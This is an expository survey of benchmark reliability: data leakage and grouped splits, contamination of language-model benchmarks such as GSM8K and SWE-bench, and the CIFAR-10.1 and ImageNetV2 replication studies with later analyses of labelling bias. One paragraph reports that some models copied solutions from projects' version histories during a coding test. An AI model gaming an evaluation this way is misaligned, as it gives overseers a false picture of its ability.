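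Shared sources are harder to find than duplicates because the series need not be identical. One UCR dataset contains muscle signals from five people making different hand grasps, and all five appear in both the training and the test part. A model can learn how each person's signals look for each grasp, so its score doesn't show how well it would recognise a sixth person's grasps. In a related dataset, the task is to identify which of the five people produced a signal. The same people must then appear in both parts, but the test signals should come from separate recording sessions. Each person was recorded in only one session, and the split shuffles that session's repetitions between training and test, so a model could rely on features of the session, such as electrode placement.

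The usual remedy is a grouped split, which puts all the records from one source in either the training set or the test set, as Bledsoe did with his writers. Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping data from both of a patient's eyes in the same set if the model will be used on new patients, and holding out whole hospitals if it will be used in new hospitals. Cross-validation doesn't correct a faulty split. It divides the data into several parts and uses each part once as the test set. If records from one person are spread across the parts, the scores may agree closely and still all overstate how well the model will perform on new people.

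### Language models and GSM1k

Large language models learn from text collected across the web, which includes many published benchmarks along with their answers. Developers try to filter these out, but outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. They can instead write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test set modelled on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models, working from GSM8K examples with a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. After this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's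 answers, 1,205 problems remained. The team kept them private.

Models could score lower on GSM1k because its problems were harder, so the researchers ran several checks. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two older language models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both benchmarks.

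The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points, so an 8-point drop is far too large to be chance. A drop of one or two points in a single model could be chance, so the evidence for these smaller drops is that they recur across a model family.

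Even models with large drops in accuracy could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the problems in GSM1k, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. A few leaked items therefore need not raise a score much, and a model can do better on an old benchmark than on a new one without having seen the old test items. They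 suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

### Contaminated benchmarks in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that had become a standard measure of coding ability. In each task, a model must fix a problem in a public software project, and the original fix is also public. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one language model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

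Faulty tests made the contamination more damaging. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name missing from the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains so close to that limit could easily come from remembering the original fixes.

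OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation, citing its estimate in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Those models found the answers during the test, so removing the answers from the training data would not have prevented the copying.

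The most direct evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four public base models, meaning models not yet trained further to become assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other items from the same test set. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had leaked 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

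The study then recomputed the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Across the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0% to 76.5%.

Marking leaked items wrong gives a very pessimistic estimate, since a model might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only about 20% of the items were not marked as leaked, so ERNIE must have got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. It may also have memorised items that it didn't write out, so its accuracy on new arithmetic problems could be well below 86%, and measuring that would require new problems.

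Exact copying is a strict test of memorization, and weaker signs are harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three frontier models to guess missing parts of benchmark items. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks, but according to the study, patterns in some of the new questions may also have helped them guess. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen the item.

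### Reworded copies

Developers usually remove contaminated text by searching for strings of words that also occur in the test set, which misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for equivalents of test problems, covering 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training data. They counted a training item as an equivalent if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

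They then trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves with either kind of copy. For MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half and 9 on the other. Training on corpus texts that resembled MuSR items but weren't equivalent to them barely changed the score.

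The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other detective test. In another experiment, reworded MuSR items made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which matches the researchers' estimate of how common such equivalents are in real training data. Accuracy on other MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The reworded items were artificial because the search had found no equivalents of MuSR items in Olmo's data.

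The gains on items without copies complicate the calculation at the start of this section, which assumed that contamination changes only the answers to memorised items. If copies of some items also improve accuracy on the others, deleting the leaked items from the test doesn't remove all the effects of contamination from the score.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Training can also prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer may add multiple-choice questions to the training data or choose the mix of training texts by how well trial models do on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider contamination malpractice, but not training on the test task. People who want a model to answer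 questions may well want to train it to do so. But its score then reflects both its general ability and how much it was trained on the task, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

New questions of the same kind don't solve this problem. A model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems will score higher on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so the difference between its two scores may be zero.

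Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the level of log C below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

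As a correction, the researchers propose giving every model the same additional training before the test. They trained all 56 models further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant. To check the method, the researchers gave the additional training to only some of the older models, which produced a gap like the one between old and new models. The gap disappeared once all the older models had received the training.

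Memorised test items could still explain this, but another experiment makes that less likely. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones when the score depended on the probability a model assigned to the text of each possible answer. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

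In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares choosing between models to choosing between a weaker student who prepared better for an exam and a better student who prepared less. Giving models equal practice before testing them makes sense for someone who wants the better student and plans to train the model further. The unadjusted score is more useful to someone who will use a model as it is, because it measures how well the model does now.

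In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the correction to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without extra practice, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of pairs were in the same order. With equal practice, it rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks thus seems to come from differences in preparation.

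The correction requires suitable training data for each task and enough training to even out differences in how developers trained their models, which is difficult if they used large private collections. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time, and this also brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test closer together. Neither version erases answers a model has already memorised, so a contaminated test still needs new questions.

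## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 in 2018, called CIFAR-10.1, and one for ImageNet in 2019, called ImageNetV2. They wanted to know whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the published scores. They repeated the procedures that had produced the original test sets as closely as they could, a method called dataset replication.

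CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were good benchmarks for studying adaptive overfitting because researchers had competed on them for almost ten years and published the code of many models, and the makers of both had documented how they collected the images. The results did not show more adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10, even though its test set had probably guided more tuning because the dataset is small and takes little compute to experiment on. They also did not support the idea that ImageNet models cope better with small changes in the pictures, which one might expect because ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each.

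### Collecting the images

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures that its creators gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the search term behind it. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would have differed from the original. The researchers listed the 25 most common terms for each of the ten classes, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and looked for new pictures under the same terms.

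The makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to pick suitable pictures, then checked their choices. For the new test set, two of the four researchers took over these roles. One followed the original labelling instructions, looked at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each search term and picked about 9,000 new ones from the remaining candidates. The other threw out pictures that were unclear or broke the instructions. The researchers then drew 2,000 of the rest at random, keeping the search terms in the same proportions as in CIFAR-10, and replaced any near-copies of each other or of CIFAR-10 images.

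The researchers limited the new CIFAR-10 test set to about 2,000 images because some keywords had few good images left, and using the last of them might have made the test harder. At that size, a model that scores 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%, which is precise enough to detect a drop of several points.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues modelled their new test set on the validation set, because most papers report their results on it. Its pictures come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they searched Flickr for the names of each class. They collected photos from the year beginning July 11, 2012, the day after the final release of the ImageNet competition data, and added a second year for classes with too few good pictures. They did not search the original dates because ImageNet might already have used up the best pictures from those years, though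 doing so would have avoided any change over time. They sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" order might itself rely on a model trained on ImageNet and favour pictures that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Many of these didn't show the right object. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures with a definition of the class and marked the pictures that contained it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it as an example of its proposed label is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six images from the old validation set, so the researchers could estimate how often the same workers accepted the old images. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

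The researchers then matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency within each class. They divided selection frequencies into five bins (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on), estimated what share of a class's old images fell into each, and drew ten new images for that class in roughly those proportions. The resulting 10,000 images, covering 1,000 classes, had an average selection frequency of 0.73.

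Finally, the researchers checked every image by hand and replaced the unsuitable ones, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white sharks" were museum models or statues, far more than in the old set. This review raised the accuracy of a ResNet, a widely used network, by about 4 points, so it can't have caused the lower scores. For both benchmarks, they ran no models on the new images until they had finished collecting them, because otherwise the new test set might have depended on the models too.

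### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on the main version of ImageNetV2. Every model scored lower on the new test set than on the old one. The table gives some examples, with accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
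| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest version) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 71.0 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set. On the new ImageNet test set, convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, lost 10.3 to 13.6 points, which the paper's abstract gives as 11% to 14%. Fisher vectors, a method from before deep networks, scored only 21% to 35% on the old ImageNet images and lost 6 to 11 points on the new ones.

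ImageNet researchers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. By this measure, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89% on the old images and the 2014 winner 93%, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The rankings hardly changed. The four best models on CIFAR-10 kept their places, and none of the 34 models moved by more than four places. On ImageNet, the four best models traded places with each other, but their new scores differed by only about 0.1 points. None of the 67 models moved by more than five places.

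One can also predict a model's new score fairly well from its old one. With accuracies in percent, the best-fitting lines are

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A slope above 1 means that models with higher accuracy on the old test set lose less accuracy on the new one. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model that scores 93% on the old images gets about 84.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 97% gets about 91.2%, so a 4-point advantage grows to almost 7 points.

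Some improvements were hard to detect on the old test set. Cutout is a training method that blanks out a random square in each training image. Adding it to one of the best networks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.12 points on the old images, which is well within the noise, and by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

### What the slopes imply about overfitting

Recht and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the new test images against their accuracy on the old ones, and on both benchmarks the slope was above 1. If most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 had come from adaptation to its 10,000 test images, later models, designed with more test scores available, would have improved on those images but hardly at all on others. The slope among the best models would then have been well below 1. The 2019 report also added five models trained with AutoAugment, a recent method that searches for useful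 ways to alter training images, and one of these had the smallest drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drops come mainly from the distribution gap, meaning that the new images are slightly harder for the models, and that years of reusing the test sets did little harm.

The conclusion is much safer for the rankings than for the scores. If adaptation had raised every model's original score by about the same number of points, the new scores would all be lower by that amount and the slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and think that testing it would require a second sample from the original distribution.

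Their cross-validation results provide some evidence against a large penalty of this kind. For CIFAR-10, they divided the training images into five parts, held out one part at a time, and retrained three networks on the other four parts plus the old test set. If the networks' designs had been fitted to the old test images in particular, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out training images. It was not:

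| Network | Old test set | Held-out training images | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

A similar experiment on ImageNet gave the same result. A ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.5% on the old validation set, about 92.6% on each of five held-out samples of training images, and 84.7% on the new test set. Researchers also tune their models to fit the training images well, so these images are somewhat affected by adaptation too. But it is hard to see how tuning could have inflated accuracy on them by the same 8 points.

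A growing adaptivity gap is harder to exclude, because the slope without overfitting might not be 1. A model that is nearly always right tends to lose fewer points on harder images than a weaker model does, so harder images alone can produce a slope above 1. If they would have produced a slope of 1.3 on ImageNet, for example, increasing overfitting could have reduced it to the observed 1.11 without being detected. Relative error rates also make the better models look less robust. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model rose by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of ResNet-110 rose by a factor of 2.3, from 6.5% to 14.8%. The slopes therefore rule out overfitting severe enough to cancel the progress on new images, but not milder overfitting. The Kaggle competitions are better evidence on milder overfitting, because their public and private test examples usually come from the same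 distribution. The gap there was typically below one point.

### Other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop

Recht and colleagues kept near-copies of training images out of the new CIFAR-10 test set. The old test set contained such copies, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. But even if 8% of the old test images were copies, as they counted, a model that scores 93% overall and gets every copy right still scores 92.4% on the other images, so the copies account for only about 0.6 points of the 8-point drop.

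The models' settings might also have suited the old images too well. The researchers retrained a VGG network with different learning rates and different strengths of two common methods against overfitting. The combination that did best on the new images raised accuracy on them only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Class imbalance did not explain the drop either. Only 8% of the new images were ships, compared with 10% of the old ones, but the best model still scored 95.5% on a version with exactly 200 images per class.

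If the new images were of an obviously different kind, a network should be able to tell them from the old ones. Recht and colleagues trained networks to do this with 1,600 images from each test set. The best network classified 53.1% of 800 other images correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. They also added half of the new images to the training set and tested a VGG network on the other half. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. This second experiment is a weak test because the added images, about 1,000, were only 2% of the training data. Still, whatever makes the new images harder must be fairly subtle.

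The new images don't seem to be harder for people than the old ones. Recht and colleagues took the images that the fewest models had classified correctly, about 5% of each test set, and showed them in random order to nine graduate students, who did not know which set an image came from. The students averaged 77.2% on the 500 old images and 78.0% on the 115 new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new. Recht and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers only the hardest images and includes so few new ones that each student's score on them has an uncertainty of about 8 points. Still, the result makes it less likely that models did worse on the new test set because it was full of blurred or ambiguous pictures. The researchers also checked the new images that every model got wrong and found that the labels were correct and the objects recognisable.

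### Newer models on ImageNetV2

The best image models of 2025 still lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, but less than the models of 2018. In *DINOv3* (2025), researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of large pretrained networks:

| Network | Old validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 |

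If we extend the 2019 line to these models, it predicts new scores of 78% to 79%, so they do about three points better than the old trend. The comparison is rough, because no model used to fit the line scored above 83%. These models also trained on far larger collections of images, which could include some of the test images, since those have been on Flickr for over a decade.

General-purpose models that answer in text show a less regular pattern. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave such models the list of classes and asked them to choose one for each image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.2% on the old images to 71.6% on the new ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 62.9% to 54.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 74.8% to 75.8%, making it the only one of the nine models in the comparison to do better on the new images.

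*DINOv3* uses ImageNetV2 to check for overfitting to the validation set. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses CIFAR-10.1 as an example of a harmful shift that a monitoring system should detect, though it wrongly describes the images as coming from a separate source. The slopes suggest that the accuracy drops mostly reflect harder images, which supports treating the new sets as tests of distribution shift.

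Label errors make small differences at the top of the ImageNet table hard to interpret. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. A model that named only objects present in the picture could therefore match at most about 88% of the original labels. PEcore matches 89.3%, so it must reproduce some of the wrong labels, presumably because the training data contain similar mistakes. Volkov and colleagues expect such problems to be about as common in ImageNetV2, because it followed the original procedure. If so, these errors and ambiguities probably explain little of the drop in accuracy between the two sets.

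### Three versions of ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues could not exactly reproduce how ImageNet's images were selected. ImageNet's creators had accepted a picture when enough workers agreed on its label, but they had not published the thresholds, and the workers in 2018 were different people. The researchers therefore built three test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using a different rule for each set to choose the ten images per class. They reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. The results above use the main version, MatchedFrequency.

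| Version | Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of selection frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old images, scored 67.0% on MatchedFrequency, 75.3% on Threshold0.7 and 80.3% on TopImages. On average, models scored about 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. That is as large as the difference on the old test set between PNASNet, the best network, and VGG-11, one of the weakest published after AlexNet. The models stayed in similar order on all three versions, and their scores again lay close to a straight line.

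These results strengthen the case for the distribution gap, because the choice of pictures alone can change scores by more than the whole drop. All three versions used the same source, dates, workers and instructions. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on the rule for accepting pictures, which few people who quote the score have seen. If the researchers had built only TopImages, they would have reported that models do slightly better on new data. They could also have built a test set harder than MatchedFrequency using only correctly labelled pictures that, on average, more than half of the workers had accepted.

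Workers accepted the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the old ones, 73% of the time compared with 71%, yet the models did 11.8 points worse on them. If selection frequency measured how hard a picture is, the two sets should have been about equally difficult. The new pictures might be harder in ways that don't stop workers from accepting them, and Recht and colleagues suggest smaller objects, colour filters or unusual poses. Alternatively, the sets may have been less closely matched than the averages indicate. Each new picture's selection frequency was a noisy estimate from as few as ten judgements, and other researchers later showed that this noise had biased the matching.

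## What explains the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set

Two groups that match on a noisy measurement may still differ in the thing measured. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two piles of coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. To find fair coins that match the rigged ones, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 does so. The recorded flips of these coins are identical to those of the rigged ones, but ten more flips of each would give about five heads. The original flips cannot reveal the mistake because they were used to select the coins.

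Engstrom and colleagues argue that most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 arose this way. For the main version of that test set, Recht and colleagues picked new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. They suspected the human labelling step was the hardest part of ImageNet to reproduce, but they didn't identify this bias.

### How noise gets past the matching

A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all potential workers who would accept its label, and ten workers' judgements give only an estimate of it. If eight of ten workers accept a picture, its true frequency may be 0.7 or 0.9, and which is more likely depends on where the picture came from. Flickr search results include many doubtful pictures, so a candidate with eight acceptances often has a lower true frequency and reached eight by chance. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round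 of selection, so the same count is less likely to be due to chance. Matching a Flickr picture to an ImageNet picture with the same count therefore tends to select a Flickr picture with a lower true frequency than its ImageNet match.

Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simple model. The true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α + β). Those of the original set follow Beta(α + 1, β), which lies somewhat higher. Each candidate gets n judgements, and the researchers keep it with a probability proportional to how much more common its count of acceptances is in the original set than among the candidates. The true frequencies in the replica then follow

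n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β).

This is a mixture of the target distribution and the unfiltered candidate pool. Suppose α = β = 2 and n = 10. The candidates follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, and the original images follow Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. The replica is 10/14 target and 4/14 candidate pool, so its mean is

(10/14) × 0.6 + (4/14) × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

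It is as if 29% of the new images had come straight from the pool with no selection at all.

Too many weak pictures get in because the researchers don't know each picture's true frequency s, only its number of acceptances, k. If they knew s, they would keep candidates in proportion to 2s, the ratio of the two Beta curves. The corresponding ratio for k is (k + 2)/7. A picture with true frequency s gets 10s acceptances on average, so its average weight is (10s + 2)/7. For s = 0.1, this is 0.43 instead of 0.2, so such pictures get in more than twice as often as they should. For s = 0.9, it is 1.57 instead of 1.8.

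The replica's average selection frequency would be 0.60, as intended, on the ten judgements used for matching. Its true mean of 0.57 would appear only on new judgements. Using 40 judgements per candidate would raise the true mean to 0.59, but no finite number would remove the bias completely.

### Asking 40 workers

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. Forty workers saw each picture, in grids that mixed old images, new images, other Flickr pictures and deliberate mismatches. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, a difference of 4.5 points. In the original measurement, the new images had scored 2 points higher than the old ones, at 73% compared with 71%.

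Both averages were much higher than before. Engstrom and colleagues had used only workers with a good record, paid them more and put more suitable pictures in each grid. They think these changes hardly affected the difference between the two sets, since the workers couldn't tell which set a picture came from. But the changes leave some doubt, so they also looked for the bias in the judgements that Recht and colleagues had collected.

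The researchers repeated the matching with five of each candidate picture's ten judgements and kept the other five as a check. The chosen pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the judgements used to choose them and 0.69 on the others. Noisier matching also made the replica harder for models, widening the accuracy gap from about 12 points with ten judgements per picture to 14 points with five.

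In another test, they first kept only the candidates that at least two of four other workers had accepted, then matched as before. The resulting test set had almost the same observed selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy on it was about 3 points higher. If matching had worked, the choice of starting pool should have made no difference.

The deficit is 2 points in the old judgements and 4.5 points in the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the difference in averages doesn't determine the effect on accuracy. For example, if half the workers had ticked nothing, the difference in averages would halve even though the pictures were the same.

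### How much of the drop remains

How much of the drop this bias explains depends on how accurate models would be on the new images if those images had the same mix of true selection frequencies as the old ones. Nobody can observe true frequencies, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated this accuracy in three ways. Each figure is an average over their collection of models.

| Method | Remaining gap, in points | Main assumption |
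|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | The original matching worked |
| Reweighting by the new judgements | 5.7 | 40 judgements reveal the true selection frequency |
| Reweighting with a jackknife correction | 4.6 | The remaining bias is proportional to 1/n |
| Model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 | The fitted curves have the right shape, and all workers judge alike |

To reweight, they grouped the new images by how many workers had accepted them, computed a model's accuracy in each group, and averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the old images. This raised accuracy on the new images by 6.0 points. But the method again matches on a noisy measure, with 40 judgements instead of ten, so it still corrects too little.

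The jackknife is a standard way to estimate such a leftover bias. It repeats the calculation with each judgement left out in turn to measure how much the answer changes when n falls from 40 to 39. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, we can use this change to calculate how far the answer would move with unlimited judgements. Engstrom and colleagues checked this assumption and found that it held only approximately, and the deviation suggests that 4.6 points is still too high.

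The last method models the noise directly. It treats each judgement as a coin toss whose chance of heads is the picture's true selection frequency, and models the true frequencies in each test set as a mixture of three Beta distributions. Engstrom and colleagues fitted these mixtures to the observed counts, then fitted a smooth curve for how a model's accuracy rises with true frequency. Averaging this curve over the old images' distribution of true frequencies gives the corrected accuracy. The results were similar with fewer than half the workers and with more flexible mixtures. The error bars come from resampling the images, so they don't include any error from choosing the wrong curves.

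By this estimate, lower selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. All three corrections also include the effects of whatever tends to go with lower selection frequency, such as clutter or an unusual view, so they don't identify what makes the pictures hard.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A one-point gain on the old images still corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new ones, but the interval includes slopes as low as 0.92, which would mean that 8% of each improvement was specific to the old images. The corrected line is therefore weaker evidence against mild overfitting than the original seemed to be.

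### What could make up the rest

The same bias may explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers tick almost everything and others very little, which adds noise that the coin-toss model leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this noise would explain more of the gap.

Workers' standards for accepting images may also have changed between the two projects. ImageNet's original workers had accepted the old images, and the replication's workers also accepted them at a high rate, while the new images had to satisfy only the replication's workers. An image that passes two somewhat different standards is probably clearer than one that passes a single standard, but too few details of the original experiment are available to measure this effect.

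Images with several correct labels are another possible explanation for the drop. A photograph may show a desk, a laptop and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but under the usual scoring only one label counts as correct. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) evaluated 315 models using annotations that list every valid label. They found that about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one label, compared with 16% of the old images. Under the usual scoring, the models lost roughly 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

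These figures probably overstate the effect because different teams annotated the two sets. If the ImageNetV2 team accepted labels more freely, models would gain more on the new images even if both sets were equally cluttered. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had the same people annotate both sets and found a much smaller difference. According to Anzaku and colleagues, that study found several labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that models do as well or better on ImageNetV2 on average, but that conclusion goes further than their results, which still show a gap for most models.

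Multiple labels and selection frequency may explain some of the same percentage points of the accuracy drop, so their effects can't be added together. For example, a worker looking for desks in a grid of pictures might miss one that is behind a laptop, which would lower that picture's selection frequency.

Shankar and colleagues also tested five people, all from the research team, on 1,000 images from each set. The five had trained for weeks on other ImageNet images and written a guide to easily confused classes, and they could consult 100 training images per class. Any valid label counted as correct.

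| Participant | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

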